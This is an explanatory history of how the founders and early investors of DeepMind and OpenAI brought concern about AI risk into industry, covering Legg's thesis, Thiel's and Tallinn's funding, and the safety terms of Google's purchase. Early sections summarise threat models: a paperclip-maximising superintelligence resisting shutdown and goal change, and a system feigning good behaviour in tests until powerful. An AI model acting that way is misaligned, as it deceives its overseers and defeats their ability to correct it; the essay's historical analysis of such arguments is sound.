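# How the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI carried concern about AI risk into industry

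## The warnings before 2010 and what it means for a risk to be recognised

DeepMind and OpenAI develop some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Some of these people believed from the start that very capable AI could be catastrophic for humanity, and they gave that belief as a reason for building it themselves.

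Concern about AI risk predates both DeepMind and OpenAI. For much of the decade before 2010, a handful of writers and two small institutes argued for taking the risk seriously, but most AI researchers who heard them were not persuaded. People who share the concern still disagree about whether taking it into industry did more good than continuing to argue from outside.

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and would later win a Nobel Prize for work on proteins. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, was an activist, according to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME. The investors Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the early advocates and later DeepMind. When OpenAI began, Musk was running the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests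 in start-ups. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Sutskever came from Google, where he researched neural networks.

### The basic argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, but its wider use had a separate origin. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he was preparing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, and asked friends for something better. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

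Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify because it was clever in only one domain. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In the 2000s the advocates spoke instead of "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay benevolent as the system rewrites itself.

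The argument for AI risk starts from the observation that a very capable system can have almost any goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team could give it this goal by mistake, by failing to specify everything else that people value. A weak system with that goal would run a paperclip factory. A superintelligent one could work out that it could make more paperclips with the metal and energy that people control, and that there would be fewer paperclips if people switched it off or changed its goal. It would therefore resist them, and go on to turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. "AI risk" here covers both AI that escapes human control and AI that a few people use to seize power.

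How long people would have to notice such a mistake depends on how fast AI improves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described two effects that would set its pace. Each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements get used up first. They expected the first effect to be stronger, partly because there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right software by the time somebody wrote it. They also warned that a system with bad goals might imitate good behaviour until it was powerful, because it couldn't reach those goals if it were destroyed. If so, good behaviour in a test would be little evidence that a system's goals were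 good.

Some of these steps are weaker than others. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would protect its goal from change, but he limited the claim to systems with a single, clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that humans have one. Nobody in 2003 could say whether real AI systems would have one. The estimate of speed rested on reasoning about software that did not exist.

Bostrom thought the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If it is possible at all, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble anyway. A superintelligence that went well could then remove other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. Yudkowsky and colleagues also favoured development, for different reasons. They considered a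 proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, to restrict such technologies worldwide. They thought the benefits of AI and the advantage it would give to whoever had it would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce, so they promoted the development of safe AI instead. They did see the danger of an arms race in which the least careful competitor wins. Still, a reader could find a case for starting an AI company in the papers of those who warned about the risk.

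### A small circle and a sceptical field

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up AI development. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes how he came to see the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 differently in late 2002. By 2005 the institute was working on the risks of AI. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on advanced AI and the future, and in 2009 it founded LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and AI.

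The institute was very small. The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in early 2011, and notes by GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2011) put its spending at about $500,000 a year. Its gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794. Thiel had given $250,000 in the year before the interview. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, found that it relied heavily on a few large donors, though the reviewer had expected many small ones. In 2007, three people, including Thiel, gave $323,000. Most of the papers and talks that the review lists for 2009 went to conferences on computing and philosophy or to the institute's own Summit, where few working AI researchers would have had to respond to them.

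Karnofsky's notes are useful because he was not hostile. He told the institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including the view that badly designed AI could threaten human survival. But he doubted that they had the right team, and he said that the people best placed to judge their arguments were "more or less ignoring you". The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. That is some evidence for the ideas, though an argument can lack a good rebuttal simply because experts have never bothered to write one.

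The other centre was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005. In its early years it had only three salaried research staff besides the director, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers (Sandberg, 2024). Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI was one topic among several at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where Yudkowsky spoke. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković that year, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that people are too quick to assume they understand AI. Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009 and found the chapter on AI outgrowing the rest. AI safety did not become a main subject of the institute's research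 until about 2010.

Among AI researchers the prevailing view was close to the opposite. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The society's page for the *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 names, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all leading figures in machine learning or robotics. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that dealt with these concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It did not dismiss the subject, though, and also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems,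 which overlaps with what people now call alignment.

The two chairs' interim summary is the best evidence of what prominent researchers were prepared to say together in 2009, though it is not a survey and may understate dissent. Other recollections are consistent with it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a later talk, Bart Selman wrote that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Legg told TIME that when he raised AGI and its dangers with job applicants at DeepMind, many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Hassabis exaggerates when he says, in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), that in 2010 "nobody was talking about AI". Horvitz and Selman described large practical applications already in use, though serious researchers mostly avoided talking about AGI.

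Selman's slides also make it harder to assign credit for the growing concern about AI risk. About five years after the panel met, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computers were starting, after half a century, to see and hear. He also cited the success of neural networks and the scale of commercial investment, but not the advocates' arguments. On his account, some researchers would have grown more concerned as the technology improved, even if no one had warned them.

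### Four audiences

In this report, an audience recognises a risk when it treats the risk as real and worth acting on. The audiences that matter for AI risk have been researchers, companies, the public and governments. They have not all recognised it at the same time, and the signs of recognition differ between them.

Papers and surveys are the obvious signs that researchers recognise a risk, but surveys can mislead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, and 10% on one version of the question. That looks like a reversal of the mood in 2009, but Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the 2009 panel, declined to answer the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported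 that he thought their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. Another survey also casts doubt on that reversal. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% of researchers raised existential risk, although a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems. What researchers choose to work on is better evidence than surveys, because a researcher can write down 5% when asked and otherwise never think about the risk.

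Companies show that they recognise a risk through their budgets and contracts, in the staff and computing power they give to safety research and the terms they accept that could make them lose money or control. Public statements are weaker evidence because they are easy to make. Hassabis, Legg, Altman and Sutskever all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, which is some evidence of their beliefs but much weaker evidence of how their companies spend money. Before DeepMind, there was little evidence of either kind. When the Singularity Institute's staff gave Karnofsky a list of signs of outside support, the only one that involved a large company was that Google had hired a friend of their community for its AGI team.

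Polls and press coverage are the usual measures of whether the public recognises a risk, but both can easily reflect something else. A July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which TIME cited, found 62% of Americans concerned about AI and 21% excited, but a person can be concerned about jobs or fake videos without thinking about losing control of machines. Familiarity can also be mistaken for recognition. In 2009 the public already knew the idea of rebellious machines from novels and films, and the AAAI panel thought that people dwelt on it too much. That familiarity may even have held back recognition of the risk among researchers, who had reason to keep their distance from science fiction.

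Laws that bind AI developers would be a sign that governments recognise the risk, and so would public institutes with the staff and access to test AI systems. Hearings and speeches are weaker signs, though they often come first.

### Builders and outside advocates

In what follows, a builder is someone who takes AI risk seriously and founds, funds or runs a company that develops advanced AI. An outside advocate argues for taking the risk seriously but does not develop such AI. Legg and Hassabis are builders. Bostrom is an outside advocate, even though he argued that somebody should build superintelligence.

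Other cases are harder to classify. Thiel and Tallinn funded advocacy and then a company. The Singularity Institute also intended to build AI. Its staff told Karnofsky that their mission was to see Friendly AI built before the unfriendly kind, and that a project to build it might one day cost several million dollars a year. They were wary of patents and commercial products because useful knowledge about AGI could help someone less careful build it first. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, chose to work commercially. The institute never built an AGI, and its influence came through writing, meetings and introductions, so its work before 2010 counts as advocacy.

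Whether the builders did more than outside advocates to get AI risk recognised depends on the audience, since a laboratory might persuade researchers without persuading governments. It also depends on what would have happened had the builders stayed away, and Selman's account suggests that part of the change would have happened anyway. A builder who makes a danger easier to see by bringing it closer has also done something different from an advocate who persuades people of it in advance.

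The changes of mind that seem to matter most are the hardest to assign to a cause. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, long thought Legg "pretty crazy" for predicting an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. Both changed their minds in 2023. By then, advocates had been making their arguments for two decades, DeepMind had existed for thirteen years, and OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, the previous November.

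## How the concern reached DeepMind's founders and first investors

Of DeepMind's three founders, Legg left the clearest record of worrying about AI before the company existed. He trained in mathematics in New Zealand and wrote software for mostly American AI companies before returning to university in 2003 for a doctorate, according to a notice for one of his talks (estropico, 2009). By then he had already worked for Goertzel, among people who wanted to build general AI.

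In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked Legg what he was working on. Legg's answer included the safety of advanced AI, neural networks, and the effect of cognitive bias on financial markets. The interview is undated, but it probably comes from around 2008, because Legg also mentioned a kind of learning algorithm that fills a chapter of his thesis. In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) said that he had been thinking about AGI safety for about 20 years. This rough recollection would put the start of his concern near the beginning of his doctorate.

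### A thesis on superintelligent machines

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics. It starts from AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter programs, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could do this, because there are infinitely many programs, but the model lets mathematicians prove things about very intelligent agents without knowing how to build one.

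Legg used the same ideas to define intelligence as a number. Suppose that an agent π can expect a total reward of V(π, μ) in an environment μ. Its intelligence is then the sum, over all computable environments, of

2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. Simple tasks therefore carry the most weight, but a top score also needs success at a great many harder ones. The definition leaves open what earns the reward, so Bostrom's paperclip maker could score very highly.

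Legg discusses the danger itself in about two pages near the end. He argued that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines, without trying to show that they would arrive. Part of his case was a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. The human cortex has about 10^14 connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which suggests around 10^16 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed 10^15, and engineers were already designing machines ten times faster. Legg admitted that nobody knew how much computing power intelligence needs, but he thought that even if his estimate was 100 times too low, computers would catch up within about ten years.

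From there he argued that people should prepare for such machines even if the chance of them was small, because the consequences would be immense. People tend to work out the ethics of a technology after it arrives, and he thought this would be too late with superintelligence. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. According to estropico's notice, Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute prize after finishing the thesis.

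This is good evidence that Legg took the risk seriously two years before DeepMind was founded, and that he was reading the advocates. It is weaker as an argument that the risk is real, because he did not explain how a superintelligent machine would cause harm, and his reasoning would apply to any technology with a small chance of enormous effects.

### The Halloween scenario

By autumn 2009 Legg had a research post at the Gatsby unit, a centre for computational neuroscience at University College London (UCL). On 31 October he spoke to about 50 people at a London meeting of UKH+, a group interested in using technology to enhance human abilities. He called the last of his 43 slides the "Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009) described the scenario two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

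Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms based on deep belief networks, a type of many-layered neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results, which would win them time on supercomputers that Legg expected to be a thousand times faster than a desktop machine. A program that was almost human-level on a desktop might become superintelligent on a supercomputer, with unpredictable results. Legg expected that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

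The sudden jump in this scenario happens when people move a program to bigger hardware, as researchers do all the time, so it does not require a machine that rewrites itself. The weak point is the assumption that a thousandfold increase in computing power could turn near-human ability into superintelligence. Wood reports no evidence for this assumption.

Wood thought it would be very hard to move researchers from other AGI work to Friendly AI, because they work independently in many countries. He also thought it reckless to count on AGI taking longer. A reader, Dirk Bruere, commented that people could probably create Friendly AI only once they understood AGI, which might be too late. Someone who accepted all this might decide that the best option left was to join one of the groups likely to build AGI first and make it careful. Legg did not go that far on his closing slide, as Wood describes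 it.

According to later accounts, Hassabis and Legg bonded after a lecture Legg gave in 2009. Wood does not mention Hassabis and may be describing a different lecture. In *DeepMind and Google*, the journalist Hodson wrote only that the two men met at UCL, where Hassabis had begun a doctorate in neuroscience in 2005.

### Legg's estimates in 2011

In 2011, with DeepMind under way, Legg answered emailed questions about AI risk, and his answers appeared on LessWrong. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster intervened. At the end of that year he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. That puts the median at about 2027. His forecast has hardly changed since. According to StationLM's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg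 (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he still gave an even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

He was far less definite about the danger. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within a year of reaching roughly human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Even so, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. A 5% risk and a 50% risk could lead to very different decisions. At 50%, starting an AGI company is hard to defend unless somebody else is going to build AGI anyway, and with less care.

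One of Legg's answers comes close to a reason for founding DeepMind. When asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, he wrote, so a purely abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. A reader objected that researchers could understand AGI without building it, by studying a set of designs and trying them out only after checking that they were safe. The objection is sound in principle, but in 2011 nobody had a design for AGI specific enough to check, and Legg could have replied that only practical work would produce one.

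He wrote that awareness of the risk was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He wanted much more money for work on the risk but doubted that money alone would help, because he thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected serious study of the subject to stay on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI might come in their lifetimes. This fits Selman's explanation of why researchers changed their minds, and it implies that a company could, even unintentionally, help to get the risk recognised by making visible progress towards AGI.

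Legg said he would think human-level AI was getting close if a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind started on the easiest part of this. In a conversation McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Hassabis recalled that the company's first big project was a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The program could not win a single point at Pong for what felt like six months, though it may have been two.

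### The Singularity Summit and Thiel's money

Hassabis describes his own motives as mostly scientific. In June 2026, he told his Stanford audience that he had wanted for more than 30 years to build AI as the ultimate tool for answering big scientific questions. DeepMind's 2010 business plan had two steps, to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else, and he remembers that it confused the few venture capitalists he could find in Britain. He began to hand over day-to-day control of the laboratory two months after the talk, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

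There is less early evidence of concern from Hassabis than from Legg. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) presents Hassabis as believing, when he founded DeepMind, that people should build AGI safely and deliberately. Mallaby's biography of him draws on more than 30 hours of conversation, but those conversations began around the time of ChatGPT's release, twelve years after the founding. By then, a founder had good reason to remember having been careful. Hassabis may well have shared Legg's concern in 2010, but nothing he said at the time shows it as clearly as Legg's thesis and slides do.

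DeepMind's founders got their American funding through the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, three months before the company's official founding on 15 November. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he needed one minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. Legg spoke there about how to measure intelligence, the subject of much of his thesis. Hassabis spoke about how to build AGI with help from neuroscience, and his opening slide showed DeepMind's name in public for the first time.

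Hassabis rejected two existing approaches. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he believed the brain was too subtle to describe this way. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical networks, which was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead. For example, recent studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and he thought AI systems should do something similar. Hodson's account of the talk contains nothing about danger.

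Accounts of how the founders met Thiel are incomplete. According to an entry on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, and Yudkowsky was the host. Altman has publicly credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding. Neither source establishes that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, though together they suggest it.

The best-known version of what happened next comes from the New York Times, as retold in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house, knowing that Thiel loved chess. He remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though they have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet him, Legg and Suleyman the next day and went on to invest about $2.25 million.

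Hassabis is the only person quoted on this scene, and he was recalling it thirteen years later. In an earlier talk, in 2017, he said that Thiel decided to invest during their first meeting and needed some persuading that a big technology company could succeed in London. His account of the chess remark may be accurate, but it explains only how he got Thiel's attention, not why Thiel thought an AGI company was worth investing in.

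Reports of the size of the investment agree once converted to the same currency. Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. At $1.60 to the pound, roughly the exchange rate at the time, Thiel's share is $2.24 million, which matches the sum in Business Insider. DeepMind would then have raised about $3.2 million, 70% of it from Thiel. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that DeepMind's entire early funding was a "couple of million dollars", but he was probably rounding down or remembering only Thiel's part.

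### What the investors wanted

Thiel knew the argument for AI risk well, since he was the Singularity Institute's biggest donor. But Hodson reports that in a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, or intelligence explosion, taking too long to come. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. A company that might bring AGI sooner was attractive to someone with that worry, while the same possibility troubled Yudkowsky.

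Thiel may also have mattered less to the decision to invest than the chess story implies. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, with championing the investment when most people saw AI as a dead end. In this account, Thiel contributed by encouraging unpopular bets and giving his partners the freedom to make them. Nosek did care about the risk, and Tallinn recalled in a talk to AI researchers in early 2015 that the two of them had promoted safety concerns at DeepMind together. But this was after the firm had invested, and Mallaby explains the investment itself as a bet against the consensus.

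Tallinn is the clearest case of someone who invested because of the danger. He came across Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008 and met him in California in March 2009. After four hours, he was convinced that Yudkowsky had a serious argument that AI would turn out badly by default. Almost no influential people were paying attention to the argument, so Tallinn set out to give it some prestige. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He also approached AI companies directly. In early 2011 he spoke to Hassabis after a conference talk, and the conversation eventually led him to invest in DeepMind and join its board.

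Those are memories from four years later, but his thinking in 2011 is also on record. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the Singularity Institute by phone that May and then by email into June. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing is worse than trying something that may turn out to be premature. He said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, whether commercial or not, and that he knew of between two and five. He expected important discoveries to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, and doubted that any large company except Google would make them. DeepMind was an AGI start-up run by a neuroscientist, which helps explain why he wanted to be close to it.

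Dario Amodei, who later led research at OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared work on AI risk to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. He was criticising the Singularity Institute's research, but his point applies even better to investing in an AGI company, because the company gets the investor's money and the benefit of the investor's reputation whether or not it takes the investor's advice.

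Tallinn saw part of this problem himself. In one email he asked Karnofsky to imagine several competing groups, each with an AI system that could predict the results of any action. He suggested that every group would feel enormous pressure to make its own system the most powerful and to sabotage the others. Companies still trying to build such a system could come under the same kind of pressure.

Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first round of investment, although some accounts call him one of its original backers. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, too little to control it. He invested to gain a hearing rather than control, an approach he called "invest-to-be-heard". It let him hang around in a start-up's kitchen and talk about AI safety to anyone who would listen. He did the same on a smaller scale at Vicarious, another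 AI company. Musk, who met Hassabis in 2012, also took a stake in DeepMind.

By early 2015 Tallinn thought this was working. He told the researchers that the safety concerns had resonated with DeepMind's team. As evidence, he pointed out that DeepMind and Vicarious had both signed an open letter calling for AI to be robust and beneficial, and that DeepMind had played a key role in organising the conference where he was speaking. These are real signs of recognition, but they were fairly easy to give, since neither required a company to give up money or control. It is also hard to separate Tallinn's influence from that of Legg, who had been giving talks about the danger for more than a year before Tallinn met Hassabis.

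Tallinn was not entirely comfortable as a director. At lunch, Hassabis showed him a video of DeepMind's program playing the Atari game Breakout. The program had learned to win by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn marvelled at it as a technologist, but he also thought he was watching a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with a sudden ability that nobody expected. Yet he did not conclude that DeepMind should slow down. He compared AI development to launching a rocket, where the builders should first maximise acceleration and then give steering increasing priority, though he did not say how they would know when to shift.

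On this evidence, the belief that AGI was possible did more than concern about risk to get DeepMind its first money. The concern still mattered because it had brought the believers together. The Singularity Institute was wary of commercial work on AGI, but its conference helped DeepMind find its main investor. British investors had not known what to make of Hassabis, and few other events in 2010 could have put him in front of a billionaire who already took AGI seriously. He might have found the money elsewhere, and he said at Stanford that he would have pursued AI in academia if the company had failed, but progress would probably have been slower.

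## The safety terms of Google's purchase of DeepMind

By the end of 2012 DeepMind had a growing reputation but no product to sell, and its main investor had lost interest in investing more. Google bought the company in January 2014, after agreeing to limits on what it could do with the technology. These terms are stronger evidence that Google recognised AI risk if it accepted them because of that risk and if they actually restricted what it could do.

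### Google, Facebook and Musk

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Thiel stopped investing because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby said at a 2026 event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the investors wanted to know where the product was. Hodson, however, reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund the research by designing games. Both accounts could be right if DeepMind could pay its staff in 2013 but had no obvious source for the much larger sums it would need for computing power. Hassabis also disliked fundraising, and a rich owner would spare him most of it.

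Larry Page, who co-founded Google and was then its chief executive, approached DeepMind. Musk may have prompted him by boasting about his own stake in the company. Unlike the London venture capitalists, Page didn't need persuading that AI was worth pursuing. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

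Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. He and his co-founders wanted Google's money and computers but did not want to give up control of whatever they built, so they asked for a board to oversee the technology. Suleyman pressed hardest for it. The idea may be older than the talks with Google. In *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a LessWrong discussion from January 2014, one commenter, writing from memory, said that DeepMind had been considering an ethics board before the purchase and that Bostrom's institute had spoken to the company about safety standards. If the commenter remembered correctly, outside advocates helped shape the founders' demand.

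DeepMind had no revenue, so it could make demands of Google only if Google believed it could walk away. Suleyman bluffed about how much support DeepMind could expect from its billionaire backers. These included Thiel and Musk, but Thiel was no longer willing to fund its growth. Hassabis looked to Facebook for a more solid alternative.

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis went to see Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, mainly to keep Google from pulling out and to make it move faster. Over dinner at his house, Zuckerberg said that AI was amazing and that Facebook would make it central to its business. When Hassabis later brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than those technologies. Facebook offered more money than Google, but it was indifferent to the founders' concerns about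 governance, and they turned the offer down.

That refusal shows that the founders wanted something besides the highest price. It is weaker evidence that they put safety first, since Mallaby attributes it to Zuckerberg's lack of conviction about AI. Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind casts more doubt on whether safety came first. He was worried about AI and supposedly wanted to safeguard the company for humanity, but Hassabis told him that he lacked the computing power. The LessWrong reviewer found conflicting accounts of whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more autonomy, and thought that DeepMind chose Google mainly because it credibly promised computing power.

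Hassabis may not have seen a conflict between computing power and safety. Mallaby writes that he hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers into one team, similar to the Manhattan Project. Under that plan, having a rich owner with enormous computers was itself a safety measure. The plan also assumed that the owner could be trusted or restrained, and the board was meant to provide the restraint.

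### The terms and the price

Google agreed to an ethics and safety board with outside members, and to keep DeepMind's work out of military and intelligence use. DeepMind would stay in London, as Hassabis had always insisted. In *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, Mizroch (2015) reported that DeepMind had made the board a condition of the sale.

At the time of the military ban, it was an open question whether Google would do military work. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. They also reported a rumour that Google might leave a robotics contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, even though it was winning. If Google was already backing away from military work, the ban required it to give up little in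 2014. The ban later became harder to keep, and by 2026, according to a former researcher's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Google had signed a deal giving the Pentagon its AI without restrictions on killer robots.

DeepMind stayed in London, thousands of miles from Google's headquarters, but distance alone gave nobody there the legal power to refuse an order from Google. Mallaby discusses the location as a question of British industry, and rejects the common complaint that Britain sold a national champion too early. He thinks Hassabis cunningly got Californians to pay for research in London.

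Google did not announce a price, and the highest published figure is more than 50% above the lowest. Bosker (2014), in *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation*, gave an estimated price of $400 million. Lin and Selinger wrote "nearly half a billion dollars", and Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher whose Swiss laboratory had trained Legg, wrote about $500 million. Later in 2014, MIT Technology Review gave more than $600 million, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. Hodson gives $600 million, and Mallaby gives £400 million, or $658 million. The early figure of $400 million may have been the price in pounds with the wrong currency sign. The later figures are close to one another and probably more accurate.

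The founders and investors did well by any of these figures. Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return, which would be about £70 million on Thiel's £1.4 million. Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million. The founders gave up some money by refusing Facebook, but they could still get rich from a deal that included safety terms.

### An agreement that nobody has published

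For five years the public knew little more than that a board was supposed to exist. In 2019, Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that DeepMind and Google had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the purchase. Senior barristers in London had drafted it. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Google could not take over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

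These claims rest on anonymous sources, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. Suleyman had given the claim about AGI some support on the record two years earlier. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* recounted in 2017 that he said the internal board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which he placed 10 to 30 years away. Reports in 2014 had suggested a wider role. The Information, the technology news site that broke the story, wrote that the board would set rules for how Google could use DeepMind's technology, which would have covered products already in development.

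If Hodson's source was right, the agreement would have made it harder for Google's leaders to use an AGI for their own ends. It would have done less to protect against an AGI escaping human control, because the people who built the system would also have sat on the board that judged it. The board may have had the power to halt dangerous research before an AGI existed, but Hodson does not describe such a power.

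Neither company has published the contract, so its strength is hard to judge. The most important unknown may be who would decide whether a system counted as AGI. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies, and Google could have kept control of a very capable system by arguing that it was not AGI. It is also unclear who could have enforced the contract. After the sale Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a subsidiary would have difficulty suing its parent. Even without a contract, the founders could threaten to resign and take staff with them, which might have worried Google more than a lawsuit.

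The board itself was almost as obscure. In June 2015 Mizroch asked Suleyman who was on it, how it chose its members and what powers it had, and Suleyman would not say. Asked why it was secret, he said he had raised the same question with Page and completely agreed, but that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". On his account, the secrecy was Google's choice. Google had been more open about the council it set up in 2014 on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links about them. It made that council's membership public and opened its meetings. In *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hassabis described DeepMind's board as made up of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and said that their names would probably come out "shortly". The board's only known meeting took place at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk among the guests.

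### Why Google agreed

Two people who were at Google at the time give different reasons why it accepted the terms. Its finance chief recalls that the company's leaders were already worried about AI getting out of control, in which case the founders were asking for something Google partly wanted anyway. Its chief negotiator says Google agreed only because it wanted Hassabis.

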